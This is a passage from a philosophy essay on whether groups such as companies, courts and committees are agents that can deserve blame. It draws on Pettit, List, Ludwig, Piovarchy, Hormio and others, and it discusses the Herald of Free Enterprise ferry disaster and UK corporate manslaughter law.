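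Pettit's replies to the first two views rely on the discursive dilemma. In his example of the worker-owned company, every worker opposes giving up the pay rise, but their votes on the premises commit the company to giving it up. So "the company is in favour of the sacrifice" can't be shorthand for what the workers favour. A group also can't always speak with the voice of the majority, as Hobbes supposed it could, because majority votes may contradict each other. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit adds that a spokesperson need not report attitudes the group already has. If the members have authorised her to speak for them, she can give the group a goal by saying that the group has it.

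Pettit relies on Dennett to argue against the third view. He argues that if we succeed in interpreting a group as an agent, then it is one, and nothing about it is fictional.

Moen accepts that a group's official views may differ from its members' honest opinions. But he thinks these views can still be the ones the members want the group to have, given how they expect others to vote. He also denies that a group is an agent just because we can successfully interpret it as one, since we may understand the group better by looking at its members.

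Pettit seems right to reject the simplest version of the expressive view, on which "the company believes" always means "most of its members believe". He is less convincing about the pragmatic view. The discursive dilemma does not arise for a firm whose founder decides everything, and talk of what that firm wants may well be a way of talking about what the founder wants. His reply to the theoretical view depends on Dennett's definition of agency. If we accept only List's weaker principle, the success of a model that treats countries as agents is some evidence that they are. We would still have to ask whether a model of the politicians in each government would do better.

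Manuel Velasquez would not count even a very successful prediction as evidence that a group really has beliefs. He holds that groups have only "as-if" intentionality, while conscious minds have intrinsic intentionality. In his view, someone who says that a company wants a contract is ascribing only the as-if kind, like a driver who says that her car doesn't want to start.

This disagreement is about what beliefs and aims are. Observing a company's behaviour can't settle it, because a firm with as-if aims could behave exactly like a firm with real ones. A company can have beliefs if a belief is any state that represents how things are and guides action, but if only conscious minds have beliefs, the company would have to be conscious. List's definition does not mention consciousness, so a firm that Velasquez would describe as having only as-if intentionality could be an agent in List's sense.

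### What sentences about groups commit us to

Companies ship valves and courts overturn rulings, but we may still need these tests to tell whether such groups are agents.

Ludwig, in *The Ontology of Collective Action*, argues that the grammar of such sentences is misleading. "We built a boat" looks just like "I built a boat", except that it seems to name a group as the builder. But it can mean either that each of us built a boat or that we built one together. Ludwig analyses the two readings roughly as follows:

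- *Distributive reading*: for each of us, there was an event of which that person was the only agent, and it was the building of a boat.
- *Collective reading*: there was an event of which each of us was an agent and nobody else was, and it was the building of a boat.

The two readings differ in whether there is one event for each person or a single event for all of us. On both readings, only individual people are agents of the events. The group still exists, because "we" refers to it, but it isn't an additional builder. It also doesn't need to have intended to build a boat. Ludwig imagines people who mean to build a tree house but take the wrong plans out of the drawer and so build a boat.

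Institutions look harder to analyse in this way. In 1954 the United States Supreme Court reversed its 1896 ruling that racial segregation was constitutional. None of the 1954 justices had been on the Court in 1896, so they were not reversing their own ruling. It seems that only the Court itself could have reversed a ruling of its own.

Ludwig answers that "the Supreme Court" works as a description, and that who fits it depends on the time in question. "The fugitive has been recaptured" similarly describes someone as a fugitive because of what was true before the recapture. The sentence about the Court could likewise be about justices in 1954 overturning what different justices had decided in 1896.

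This removes one quick argument for realism about group agents, because "the company shipped the valve" can be true even if only people are agents. But it doesn't show that the company isn't an agent. Ludwig says he is asking whether the truth of such sentences requires group agents, not whether some groups happen to be agents. He does also claim that only individuals are agents, and he sees no reason in these sentences to ascribe beliefs or desires to groups. But List ascribes them on the grounds that they help to explain what groups do, and we can't determine by analyzing grammar whether he is right about that.

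### A formal criterion

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond propose a mathematical version of the explanatory test. They are mainly concerned that several AI systems might together form an agent without anyone intending it, but their criterion applies to groups of any kind. It compares a detailed model, in which several agents make decisions, with a simpler model that treats them as a single agent.

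They first define an agent. In their main definition, a decision-maker is an agent with a certain goal if it responds with a policy that serves the goal as well as possible, whatever the other decision-makers do and however the world works. This is too easy to satisfy, because every policy serves a goal equally well if all outcomes are equally good for that goal. They therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if some change in circumstances would change its policy.

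The thermostat is not a non-trivial agent, because its policy of closing the switch when the room is cold would stay the same even if someone rewired the system so that closing the switch made the room colder. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, combining parts whose policies never change cannot produce a non-trivial agent. This result may apply to a valve maker in which everyone would follow the old shipping instruction whatever happened.

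The next step is to compare the models. Call the detailed model M and the simpler one M\*. We need a translation τ from the outcomes in M to the outcomes in M\*, and a translation ω from changes we could make in M to changes in M\*. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if, for every change y that ω covers,

τ(outcomes of M after y) = outcomes of M\* after ω(y).

We can treat several decision-makers as a single agent if a simpler model that combines them into one meets two conditions. The first is that we get the same answer whether we work out the effects of a change in the detailed model and then simplify, or simplify first and then work out the effects. The second is that the combined decision-maker meets the definition of an agent.

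One of their examples involves two agents who share the same goal. We can imagine them as the valve maker's inspection and packing departments, each of which must either keep its old schedule or switch to a new one. The table shows the benefit to the firm, which is all that either department cares about.

| | Packing keeps the old schedule | Packing switches |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection keeps the old schedule | 1 | 0 |
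| Inspection switches | 0 | 2 |

Suppose that each department makes the best choice it can, given what the other is doing. The detailed model then has two stable outcomes. If both departments have switched, neither has a reason to go back, and if both are on the old schedule, neither has a reason to switch, because switching alone would reduce the benefit from 1 to 0. The simpler model has only one outcome, because a single agent in charge of both departments would always switch them together and get 2. Because the two models predict different outcomes, the departments don't count as one agent.

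Now suppose each department chooses assuming that the other will adapt to its choice. Both will switch, the two models agree, and the departments do count as a single agent. So sharing a goal isn't enough to make two departments one agent. A weekly planning meeting might do so without changing what either wants.

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. The citizens had different preferences about pollution, and each country set its pollution level by some voting method. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels with a model that treated each country as one agent. They compared the model's errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original levels.

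| Voting method | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level that is best for them in total. The one-agent model was bound to do well here, because adding up the citizens' preferences produces exactly the kind of formula the model assumes for a country. The result for the median vote is more informative, since nothing guaranteed it, and the model's error was still almost 89 per cent lower than the baseline's. When each country followed the preferences of a randomly chosen citizen, the model did worse than the baseline.

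The simulation is a deliberately simple proof of concept and does not show that real countries are agents. But it bears on Moen's argument. The detailed model treats every citizen as a player pursuing their own preferences, and under median voting each country still behaves much like a single agent. So even when a group's members pursue their own ends, it is not necessarily a mistake to model the group as an agent.

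Moen could reply that the countries are still theoretical fictions, since the detailed model explains everything that happens. The formal criterion can't settle this, because it requires the simpler model to match the detailed one but not to explain anything better. Jørgensen and colleagues say they do not claim to have captured everything philosophers mean by agency.

### Agents that nobody blames

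Even if the valve maker passes every version of the test, it might not be open to blame. Pettit notes that a hive of bees acts for discernible goals like a single animal, keeping itself going as food sources, nesting sites and dangers change. A beekeeper can use those goals to predict where a swarm will settle, but if it settles in someone's chimney, nobody thinks the swarm has behaved badly.

List makes the same distinction between free will, which he treats as a descriptive matter, and responsibility, which he treats as a moral one. He mentions the philosopher Kendy Hess, who argues that corporations act for their own reasons and are therefore free and morally responsible. List agrees that they arguably meet his conditions for free will, but thinks responsibility also requires moral agency.

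Passing the test does not give the firm any claims on other people either. The competitor who predicts the firm's bids by assuming it wants the shipyard's contract has no reason to think she owes the firm the contract or would wrong it by winning.

Failing the test matters more, because only an agent can be a moral agent, so a group that is not an agent can't deserve blame. Ludwig observes that if individuals are the only agents, the blame for what groups do must fall on them, though it need not be divided into shares. If the valve maker passes, it has met only the first condition for being open to blame. It might respond intelligently to every change in its costs and still be unable to treat a customer's injury as anything but another cost.

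## What blame requires beyond agency

A valve maker that can treat an injured customer only as a cost has goals and does harm, but so does a fox in a henhouse. To deserve blame, the firm must be able to do something that the fox cannot. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, holds that we can properly hold an agent responsible if it is a moral agent, has the relevant information and has a free choice. He builds on an earlier version by himself and Pettit, which Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, uses as the standard account. The two versions together give four conditions:

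- *A morally significant choice*: the agent can do something right or wrong, good or bad.
- *Evidence*: it has the information it needs to judge its options morally, or could reasonably get it.
- *Grasp of moral reasons*: it can judge which options are right or permissible, and let that judgement guide what it does.
- *Control*: it is free to choose between the options, and its choice settles what it does.

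A nurse may inject the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled it. She makes a choice with serious consequences, understands morality and controls her actions, but nobody should blame her, because she lacks evidence that the drug is the wrong one.

### How procedures could meet the conditions

List sees no reason why an organisation could not have procedures for making moral judgements and acting on them. Suppose the valve maker sets up an ethics review. Staff must send it every report of a faulty valve, its members must decide whether the risk to users is acceptable, and no batch can leave the factory without its approval. The members learn that a valve for hospital oxygen lines sometimes sticks, but approve the next batch anyway because a large order is due.

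| Condition | How the valve maker meets it | How another firm might fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Morally significant choice | Shipping the batch endangers patients | It is choosing a colour for its lobby |
| Evidence | Reports of sticking valves reach the review | A supplier forged a certificate, and no reasonable check would have caught it |
| Grasp of moral reasons | The review has to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and the firm acts on its verdict | Its procedures compare only costs and revenues |
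| Control | The review could have stopped the batch | A government order forces it to ship |

List thinks companies can easily meet the evidence condition, since they can gather information at least as well as a person can. The control condition is harder to meet, because the company's own intention must be the difference-making cause of what it does. A person's spasm fails this requirement, and a shipment that left the factory because a driver loaded the wrong pallet might fail it too.

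The review's power to stop a batch is important. If the review could only give advice that no one had to read, someone in the firm would be making moral judgements, but those judgements would not guide what the firm did.

These conditions also seem to let firms avoid blame by failing to meet them. If the valve maker abolished its ethics review and compared only costs and revenues, it might no longer be the kind of agent that deserves blame. List proposes that the law should refuse to license powerful organisations in high-stakes industries unless they can show that they have procedures for meeting the conditions, much as universities need accreditation. If the operator of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* did fail to meet them, he says, nobody should have allowed it to run ferries. Licensing would prevent some responsibility gaps, but it leaves open whether to blame a firm that operates without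 meeting the conditions.

The reviewers, being people, can understand the moral reasons why a sticking oxygen valve matters, but the firm itself may not be able to. LeBar (2019) stresses that a defender of corporate moral agency has to show that the organisation itself has the relevant capacities, not just the people in it. The ethics review partly does this by connecting the reviewers' understanding to the firm's decisions. Critics doubt that any procedure could do the same for feelings.

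### The objection from feeling

In a 1962 essay, P. F. Strawson drew attention to the *reactive attitudes*, such as resentment, indignation, gratitude and guilt, which are our natural responses to the good or ill will that people show in how they act. Many philosophers have since understood blame as resentment or indignation, through which we demand that the wrongdoer take the victim seriously. A wrongdoer normally meets this demand by feeling guilty. A company can issue an apology, but if it can't feel guilt, it seems unable to meet the demand.

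Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, break this objection down by asking what guilt does. It seems to do three things:

- *It motivates.* Someone who feels guilty wants to make amends because of what she did, and not only to avoid a penalty.
- *It directs attention.* Moral feelings keep a harm in view when other concerns compete with it. The philosopher Paul Russell compares people who lack them to people who feel no fear in the face of danger.
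- *It hurts.* Indignation is partly retributive, so an apology may seem inadequate if the wrongdoer feels no pain at what she did.

Björnsson and Hess argue that a company can be in a state that plays the role of guilt without any feeling. They call this state a "moral equivalent" of guilt and leave open whether it is really guilt. They claim only that if organisations can have equivalents of beliefs and desires, they can also have equivalents of guilt and indignation. They accept that some readers will reject this conclusion and so give up the idea that companies are agents.

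Their example is Acme, a small chemicals manufacturer. A competitor, B-Corp, claims that Acme's profitable new production line has polluted a river. Acme's preliminary investigation suggests that the accusation may be right, since the line lacks certain safety measures and has been using more solvent than it should. Acme's response matches many of the features of guilt:

| Feature of guilt | What Acme does |
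|---|---|
| Believing that one is to blame | The board votes to adopt the position that Acme is responsible |
| Dwelling on the fault | Acme hires a consultant to find out what contributed to the pollution |
| Anger at oneself and submissiveness | It reprimands the managers responsible and becomes "excessively cooperative" on other environmental issues |
| Making amends | It starts on an expensive clean-up and gives money to causes connected with the river |
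| Changing one's ways | Staff take more care over the environment, until this becomes a norm |

Acme may have first adopted its policy of taking responsibility to protect its image. Björnsson and Hess reply that people's willingness to apologise may also have evolved for strategic reasons, and that an apology can still come directly from recognising a wrong. *Corporate Moral Credit* similarly allows that a company's motives can deserve moral credit while it still cares about profit.

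Acme can direct its staff's attention to moral matters just as it does to profit, through policies, promotions and penalties. It can also hire people who are good at spotting likely wrongs. As for pain, Björnsson and Hess point out that if Acme changes its values, its new values will conflict with habits and commitments based on the old ones. Acme has reason to avoid this disruption, and they think the disruption can satisfy the retributive side of indignation as well as pain can.

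Suppose a fuller investigation then finds that the pollution came from B-Corp's own plant. Acme withdraws its apologies, publishes the findings and considers how to retaliate. Björnsson and Hess count this as the equivalent of indignation. They add that Acme could go through all this without any of its members feeling guilty or indignant, or even believing that Acme had done wrong.

### Is an equivalent enough?

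Piovarchy reports an objection by the philosopher Christopher Thompson, who thinks that blame aims to bring the wrongdoer's understanding of the wrong into line with the victim's. This requires wrongdoers to care about the people they hurt, not just to believe that they are to blame and act as if they felt guilty. According to Thompson, groups can't care in this way because their attitudes are always directed at propositions, never at people. Acme can accept that it harmed the residents downriver, but it can't care about them. Thompson concludes that we can only manage such an agent, as we would a dangerous object.

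One could reply that caring consists in what an agent values and how it acts. Piovarchy credits two reviewers with the example of a company that buys safety equipment for its employees even though this lowers its long-term profits. Björnsson and Hess likewise hold that caring requires an agent to notice morally relevant facts, respond to them for non-strategic reasons, and re-examine its priorities after responding badly. Thompson would presumably answer that an agent could do all this and still not care.

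Björnsson and Hess argue convincingly that companies can have the motivation and attention involved in guilt, since companies have ordinary means of producing both. Their argument about pain is weaker. Reorganising Acme may make its employees miserable, but it doesn't hurt Acme itself. Piovarchy, who thinks companies can deserve blame, also doubts that a functional equivalent could stand in for pain, since pain seems to be bad because of how it feels. So if a wrongdoer must suffer for blame to succeed, no company is a suitable target. But most of what we ask of a company after a disaster, such as an honest account, compensation and a change of practice, doesn't depend on its suffering.

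Hormio (2024), in *Collective Agents as Moral Actors*, objects instead that Björnsson and Hess make organisations look too rational and mechanical. If Acme's apology simply follows from its policies, and no member feels any guilt on its behalf, then in her view it isn't a real apology. Acme has accepted only that it caused the damage, and it pays under the rule that polluters pay. Existing policies also can't deal with wrongs that nobody foresaw. When a new form of cyberbullying appears, someone has to recognise it as bullying before a policy can cover it. Hormio doubts that an organisation would spend time on such questions if none of its members felt any moral pull to.

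Björnsson and Hess can partly answer Hormio's objection, because they allow that Acme may employ people with a good practical understanding of guilt. They also agree that Acme's reactions would normally be deeper if its members shared them. The objection is strongest against the version of the story in which nobody at Acme thinks it did anything wrong.

Even so, an organisation's apology may be sincere or insincere, and outsiders can look for evidence either way. According to *Corporate Sincerity*, a company is sincere when it means to express certain values and those values guide what it says or does. The residents downriver could therefore learn more from Acme's next production plan than from the wording of its apology.

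### Blame for what an agent judges unimportant

Piovarchy thinks the standard conditions for blame excuse some companies that plainly deserve it. He imagines a company whose founding rules forbid it to consider any reason for protecting the environment at the expense of profit. It cuts down trees around a village in the Amazon, pollutes the groundwater and bribes officials. A villager learns that the company's procedures prevent it from acting differently. On the standard account, the company is not to blame, because it lacks control or cannot make the relevant moral judgement. Piovarchy expects many people to keep blaming it, partly because it cannot consider the villagers.

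One reply is to trace the blame back to an earlier time. Niels de Haan argues that a group can be to blame for making itself incapable of acting morally, for example by sliding into greed. Piovarchy objects that the villager isn't blaming the company for failing, years ago, to preserve its ability to consider forests. The particular harm may also have been impossible to foresee then.

He prefers *attributionism*, on which an agent deserves blame for an act if the act expresses an objectionable judgement about what matters. Attributionists agree that lack of control usually excuses people, but they explain this differently. If someone fails to save a drowning child because he is tied up, his failure doesn't express a view about the worth of the child's life. The company's pollution does express a view, because the company knows that the chemicals will harm the villagers and doesn't treat this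 as a reason to stop. Piovarchy contrasts this company with Wonka Co., which poisons a river but hasn't shown that it thinks the harm unimportant, because it doesn't know what its waste does and has no reason to check.

Piovarchy draws on a similar argument about psychopaths. Some philosophers excuse psychopaths on the grounds that they can't understand moral reasons. But a psychopath can understand that stabbing someone would cause pain and frustrate the victim's wish to live, and still judge that this is no reason not to do it. Attributionists think that judgement is enough to make the psychopath blameworthy.

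This account also answers Thompson. Attributionists see blame as a protest against the attitude that the wrongdoer expressed, and a protest can have a point even if its target never feels guilty. People blame historical figures and foreign governments that will never hear of it. Piovarchy adds that the usual argument for requiring control has less force for groups. The argument is that it is unfair to subject people to something as unpleasant as blame for what they could not avoid. If companies feel no pain, blaming them can't be unfair in that way. He mentions that someone might therefore require control before blaming a person but not before blaming a company, though he doesn't defend this position.

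On this view, what goes on inside a group can make it more or less blameworthy. Piovarchy suggests that, other things being equal, a government is more to blame for an immoral decision that all its voters supported than for one that only 51 per cent supported, because the decision is more fully the government's own. But if a government keeps making immoral decisions that most of its voters oppose, its procedures may be biased towards such decisions, which can make it more blameworthy. And if its decisions are so haphazard that they express no stable view, it may be more like a young child than a responsible adult.

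The standard conditions seemed to let the valve maker escape blame by abolishing its ethics review. According to attributionism, the firm still deserves blame if it then ships valves that it knows will injure people, because it has treated their injuries as unimportant.

The argument is weakest where it moves from ignoring a reason to judging that it doesn't count. The Amazon company has never considered whether the villagers matter, because its rules prevent the question from arising. The judgement that they don't matter may belong to the founders who wrote the rules. Piovarchy thinks the company and its founders can both be to blame, and his case is stronger if the company actively applies the rule, for instance by throwing out a report on water quality because it concerns the environment. His case is weaker if the valve maker's staff are following an old instruction that nobody now reviews,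 because it is then less clear that the instruction reflects any current judgement by the firm.

### Should we expect less of companies?

The comparison with psychopaths can also make companies seem less responsible. The legal scholar Joel Bakan argued in 2004 that the law allows corporations to pursue profit so single-mindedly that they behave like psychopaths. Hormio considers whether they should therefore count as *marginal moral agents*, whom we can hold responsible in some ways but not in others. Psychopaths and people with dementia are common examples, and we usually expect less of them than of other adults. If companies belong in this group, we may have to expect less of them too, at least until the law changes.

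Hormio rejects this conclusion without claiming that companies are moral agents. She calls them *moral actors*, meaning agents that can hold and express their own moral positions, and thinks they can be fully responsible. One of her examples is Atlantis, an invented online retailer that pays its warehouse staff badly and neglects their safety, so many leave within a few years with injured backs. It obeys the law but spends millions lobbying to keep it weak. Atlantis may never have said that its workers' health is unimportant, but it expresses that position by how it treats them.

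The position belongs to Atlantis and need not be what any director personally believes. Suppose each board member can choose two areas for investment, and too few of them choose safety. They may all value safety, but when they vote, they are thinking about how to keep Atlantis popular with shoppers. Hormio says that the organisation's *ethos*, meaning its goals, values and habits of thought, shapes what its members consider when they act in their roles.

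Hormio compares this with a moral message written on a stone. The stone can't respond to an objection, whereas Atlantis's managers can consider one and change its policies. This ability to respond to new moral concerns comes from Atlantis's members, and Hormio accepts that a collective with no moral agents among its members could not be a moral actor.

It is also her main reason for not expecting less of companies. A person with dementia can't make up for what she has lost by drawing on other people's understanding in the way a company can. Atlantis already employs thousands of people who know that a crushed spine is a serious matter, and it could put some of them in charge of safety. Björnsson and Hess similarly say that companies can often acquire missing moral capacities by hiring staff for ethical oversight, even more than people with diminished capacities can. They add that public indignation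 may give a company a reason to do so.

This is a good argument for expecting a lot of a company like Atlantis, whose priorities can change, but it works less well for Piovarchy's Amazon company. Hormio says that praise and blame would make no sense if an organisation's ethos could not change, because the organisation would carry on mechanically whatever anyone said. So if the rule against considering the environment really cannot be amended, Hormio has reason to withhold blame from the company, while Piovarchy does not. In practice, owners or courts can change nearly all company rules.

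Hormio and List disagree partly about words. Atlantis arguably counts as a moral agent in List's sense, since it can grasp moral reasons and act on them through its staff. Hormio reserves the term for agents that can respond to new moral questions and themselves feel the force of moral reasons. Both think an organisation can deserve blame, and that whether it does depends on what its members can understand. How much of the blame should go to the members is a separate question.

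### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, go much further than Hormio. They propose that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They mainly have software in mind, but they say animals and organisations can be moral agents in this sense too.

On their account, whether something is an agent depends on the *level of abstraction*, which is the set of observable features we use to describe it. At a given level, an agent must have three properties:

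- *Interactivity*: it changes its state in response to a stimulus.
- *Autonomy*: it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: it can change the rules by which it changes its state.

The valve maker could meet all three if we describe it by its orders, products and policies. It makes more valves when orders arrive, launches new models unprompted, and revises its own rules for testing them. Morality then works as a threshold on what we observe. If the threshold is a maximum leak rate, the firm is morally good when every shipment stays within it and morally evil when any shipment exceeds it.

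This gives very different results from the other accounts. Wonka Co. would be morally evil if its waste crossed the threshold, even though it had no way of knowing. So would the fox, if the threshold protected hens and the fox met the three criteria. Floridi and Sanders don't say we should blame either, because they deliberately separate an agent's morality from its responsibility.

Floridi and Sanders therefore still distinguish doing harm from deserving blame, but they use "moral agent" to mean roughly an adaptable source of good or harm. What List calls a moral agent would need further capacities. Their usage is risky because most people use the term as List does. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* treats it as comparatively uncontroversial that anything subject to moral standards is accountable for its behaviour under them. A reader who shares that assumption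 will take "the firm is a moral agent" as a claim that the firm can deserve blame, which is the inference Floridi and Sanders want to avoid.

The new use of the word may also make people less sure whether the humans involved are responsible. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, raises the question of whether a program that changes its own code could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Calling the program a moral agent in their sense doesn't answer this, since the ability to change its own rules doesn't make it responsible for anything.

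The proposal has a practical use. A regulator can stop the valve maker's shipments without first deciding whether the firm has a mind, although she could do the same by calling it a source of harm. The three criteria also help her see whether the firm can rewrite its own testing rules. If it can, correcting one faulty batch won't be enough, and she will need to check what the rules have become.

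## Whether blaming the group excuses its members

Suppose the valve maker deserves blame for shipping oxygen valves that its own ethics review knew could stick. The reviewers who approved the batch may now say that the decision was the company's and not theirs. Whether this excuse is any good depends on how the company's blame relates to their own:

- *Replacement*: the company is to blame instead of its members.
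- *Addition*: the company is to blame, and so is any member who acted wrongly.
- *Summary*: "the company is to blame" is a short way of saying that various members are.

Blaming a company excuses its members only if the company's blame replaces theirs. That would happen if every harm came with a fixed amount of blame to be shared out, but blame doesn't work like that between people. If two men push a third off a bridge, neither is only half as guilty as he would have been alone, and it is hard to see why this should change when one of the culprits is a company. A reviewer who approved a dangerous valve for the sake of a large order did something wrong, whether or not her firm is also to blame.

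Some members do have excuses. A packer who believed a false safety label didn't know what he was sending out. But he would have the same excuse if the label had come from a single dishonest colleague, so he is excused by his ignorance, not by the company's guilt. Whether people actually go easier on the staff after blaming the company is a separate question.

### The *Herald of Free Enterprise*

The *Herald* capsized off Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987. *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, the British government's summary of the case, puts the deaths at 193. The ferry had left harbour with its bow doors open. The assistant boatswain, who normally closed them, was asleep in his cabin. The first officer had to make sure they were shut, and said he thought he had seen the assistant boatswain coming. The captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge and assumed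 they were closed because nobody had told him otherwise.

Mr Justice Sheen, who led the official investigation, found all three men seriously negligent and suspended the captain's and the first officer's certificates. But he thought the underlying faults lay higher up in the company. The directors had not understood that they were responsible for the safe management of their ships, and nobody had issued clear orders about the doors. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, but managers ashore had dismissed the idea, one of them joking about whether the man on the doors was awake and sober. List quotes the verdict that the whole company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness".

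Sheen's formal finding named both the three seamen and the company, so he treated the company's fault as an addition to theirs. The criminal courts could not do the same. Prosecutors charged seven individuals and the company, by then renamed P&O European Ferries (Dover), with manslaughter. The trial judge, Mr Justice Turner, accepted that a company could in principle commit manslaughter, but in October 1990 he directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants. Prosecutors dropped the case against the other two.

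The company escaped because of the identification doctrine, under which a company could be guilty of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was personally guilty. Prosecutors could not add up the smaller failings of several managers into one large failing by the company, so they had to show that a particular senior person had been reckless. The judge found insufficient evidence that the danger of sailing with open doors would have been obvious to someone in that position. The legal scholar Eric Colvin, whom List quotes, wrote that the need to find a liable individual "stood in the way" of giving any weight to the organisation's sloppiness.

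The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removed that requirement. An organisation commits the offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. The conduct of senior managers must be a substantial part of the breach, but none of them has to be guilty of manslaughter. Jurors may consider whether attitudes or accepted practices within the organisation encouraged the failure. A court can fine the organisation, order it to correct the fault and make it publicise its conviction.

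The Act does not excuse individuals who are guilty of manslaughter themselves, so prosecutors can still charge a manager whose own gross negligence caused a death. But they cannot charge her with helping the organisation commit its offence, so a manager whose failings fell short of gross negligence may face no manslaughter charge even when the company does.

### Was there a gap to fill?

Philosophers use the *Herald* as an example of a responsibility gap. List denies that a gap alone proves that groups are responsible, but he reports Hein Duijf's suggestion that gaps at least give us a reason to revise something. We could deny that there is a gap, change our standards for blaming individuals, or accept that some groups are responsible agents.

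For some disasters, it is right to deny that there is a responsibility gap. List imagines a stampede in a town centre, caused by a chance meeting of crowds that neither the police nor the council could have foreseen. If nobody did anything wrong, nobody is to blame, so there is no gap. The *Herald* disaster was different because Sheen found faults from the car deck to the boardroom.

These findings also suggest that the gap was largely legal. A manager who dismisses a captain's request for a warning light can deserve much moral blame without being reckless in the sense that a manslaughter charge required. The company could not be convicted under the old law either, because its guilt depended on first finding a guilty individual. The failed prosecution is good evidence that the law needed changing, but much weaker evidence that the company was to blame for something no person was to blame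 for.

To get a moral gap, we have to change the story so that each manager dealt with one request, years apart, and turned it down for sensible reasons without knowing about the others. Suppose also that nobody had the job of noticing that the same warning kept coming in. The failure to connect the warnings might then belong to the company in a way that it does not belong to any manager. Even then, someone may have been at fault for not assigning that job.

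The size of a gap is also hard to measure. If blame is not a fixed quantity to share out, we have no obvious way to add up the blame of a sleeping seaman and a dismissive manager and compare the total with 193 deaths. A moment's carelessness can kill many people, so the feeling that someone must be very guilty may reflect the size of the loss rather than how badly anyone acted. This is a reason to start from what the company did instead of from how much blame seems to be left over.

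### Whose act was it?

A company can do nothing without its people, but List thinks it does not follow that any blame it deserves must in the end be theirs. He thinks that inference confuses what an act depends on with whose act it is. When a person hits someone, her muscles and cerebellum contribute, but she is the one who did it. He adds that this would still be true if some small agent were doing the work of her cerebellum. In the same way, he argues, the company's acts depend on its members' acts without being theirs. He quotes Virginia Held, who argued in 1970 that an organised group is more than a list of its members, because a full description must include their method of deciding.

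Blaming the group does not excuse its members. List holds that people can be individually responsible for what they knowingly and voluntarily did when they carried out the group's decisions, authorised them, or designed the organisation. At the ferry company, these people would be, respectively, the officers on board, the directors, and whoever wrote the ships' standing orders. He denies only that their responsibility must add up to the company's.

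List gives two reasons why there is no general formula for dividing a group's responsibility among its members. One is that nobody's vote may have made a difference. Suppose a board of nine votes seven to two against a motion to install warning lights. Each of the seven can truthfully say that the motion would have failed even without her vote. But this is a poor excuse. Under the *NESS test*, which List mentions, a person contributes to an outcome if her act was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient to produce it. Any five votes against were enough to defeat the motion, and each of the seven directors belongs to such a set of five, so all seven contributed.

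His other reason comes from the discursive dilemma. A court that votes separately on each requirement for liability can hold a defendant liable even though every judge thinks he is not liable, just as the worker-owned company could be committed to a sacrifice that every worker opposed. If only people who supported a decision can be held responsible for it, nobody can be held responsible for decisions like these.

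That condition is too generous to the judges, because they do more than vote. They also agree to decide cases this way, and they can see the result before they announce it.

### The tenure committee

Ludwig presses this point when discussing a university committee that decides on tenure, a permanent academic post. Suppose the committee must grant tenure to anyone it finds good at research, teaching and service to the university. Each of its three members thinks the candidate is weak in a different area and good in the other two. A majority therefore finds her good at each, but all three members vote against tenure. The candidate has a fair complaint, since the committee found that she met its standard and then rejected her. Yet every member voted honestly and had reasonable grounds. It seems that the committee has wronged her although none of its members has.

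Ludwig answers that we have not yet counted all the members' duties. They are responsible for setting up and running the procedure as well as for their votes. They could have agreed in advance what to do if the votes conflicted, and they should have stopped when they saw the conflict. Once we count these failures, there may be nothing left for which the committee alone is to blame. If nobody could have foreseen or noticed the problem, the rejection looks more like bad luck, and it is unclear why we should blame the committee either.

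*Against Corporate Responsibility* (2024) similarly argues that members control a group's attitudes through strategic behaviour and are therefore responsible for them. A member of the tenure committee who saw the conflict coming could have changed her vote, but only if she had guessed her colleagues' votes correctly.

Ludwig's answer is convincing for three people in a room. It is less so if the university wrote the procedure fifty years ago, each member serves for one year, and none of them has the power to change it. The people who set it up may have died, and they may have had no reason to expect the problem. Suppose the current members complain to the university, and their letters pass between offices whose staff reasonably think another office is dealing with them. If there is any blame that belongs only to a group, it is more likely to arise in a case like this. An individualist will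 want to check every office for people at fault first, and a similar check at the ferry company did find some.

### Formal results on gaps

Some theorists have asked whether a group could design its decisions so that responsibility gaps never arise. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov 2025) summarises a discouraging result that Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved in 2018 about groups whose decisions resemble the discursive dilemma. In such groups, hardly anyone can guarantee that an outcome won't happen, so a member counts as responsible if she did not do what would have been most effective in preventing it. Braham and van Hees show that such a group can avoid both gaps and "fragmented" responsibility only if one member is a dictator. Responsibility is fragmented, roughly, when different people answer for different aspects of an outcome and nobody answers for the whole.

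Under the theorem, a group that shares power could have fragmentation instead of gaps. Fragmentation may not matter much. The *Herald*'s first officer could answer for not checking the doors and the managers for refusing the lights, even if no one person answered for the whole disaster.

Jiang and Naumov study people who decide one after another, each knowing what the earlier ones chose. In their setting, you are responsible for a harm if you had a choice that would have prevented it no matter what those after you did. They imagine three factories on a river, each with 20 kg of a pollutant, where 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Factory A decides first whether to dump its waste, then B, then C.

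| What happens | Who is responsible | Order of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Only C dumps | C, which could have saved the fish | First |
| A holds back and B dumps | B, which could have left C answerable for any deaths | Second |
| A dumps | A, which could have left B or C answerable | Third |

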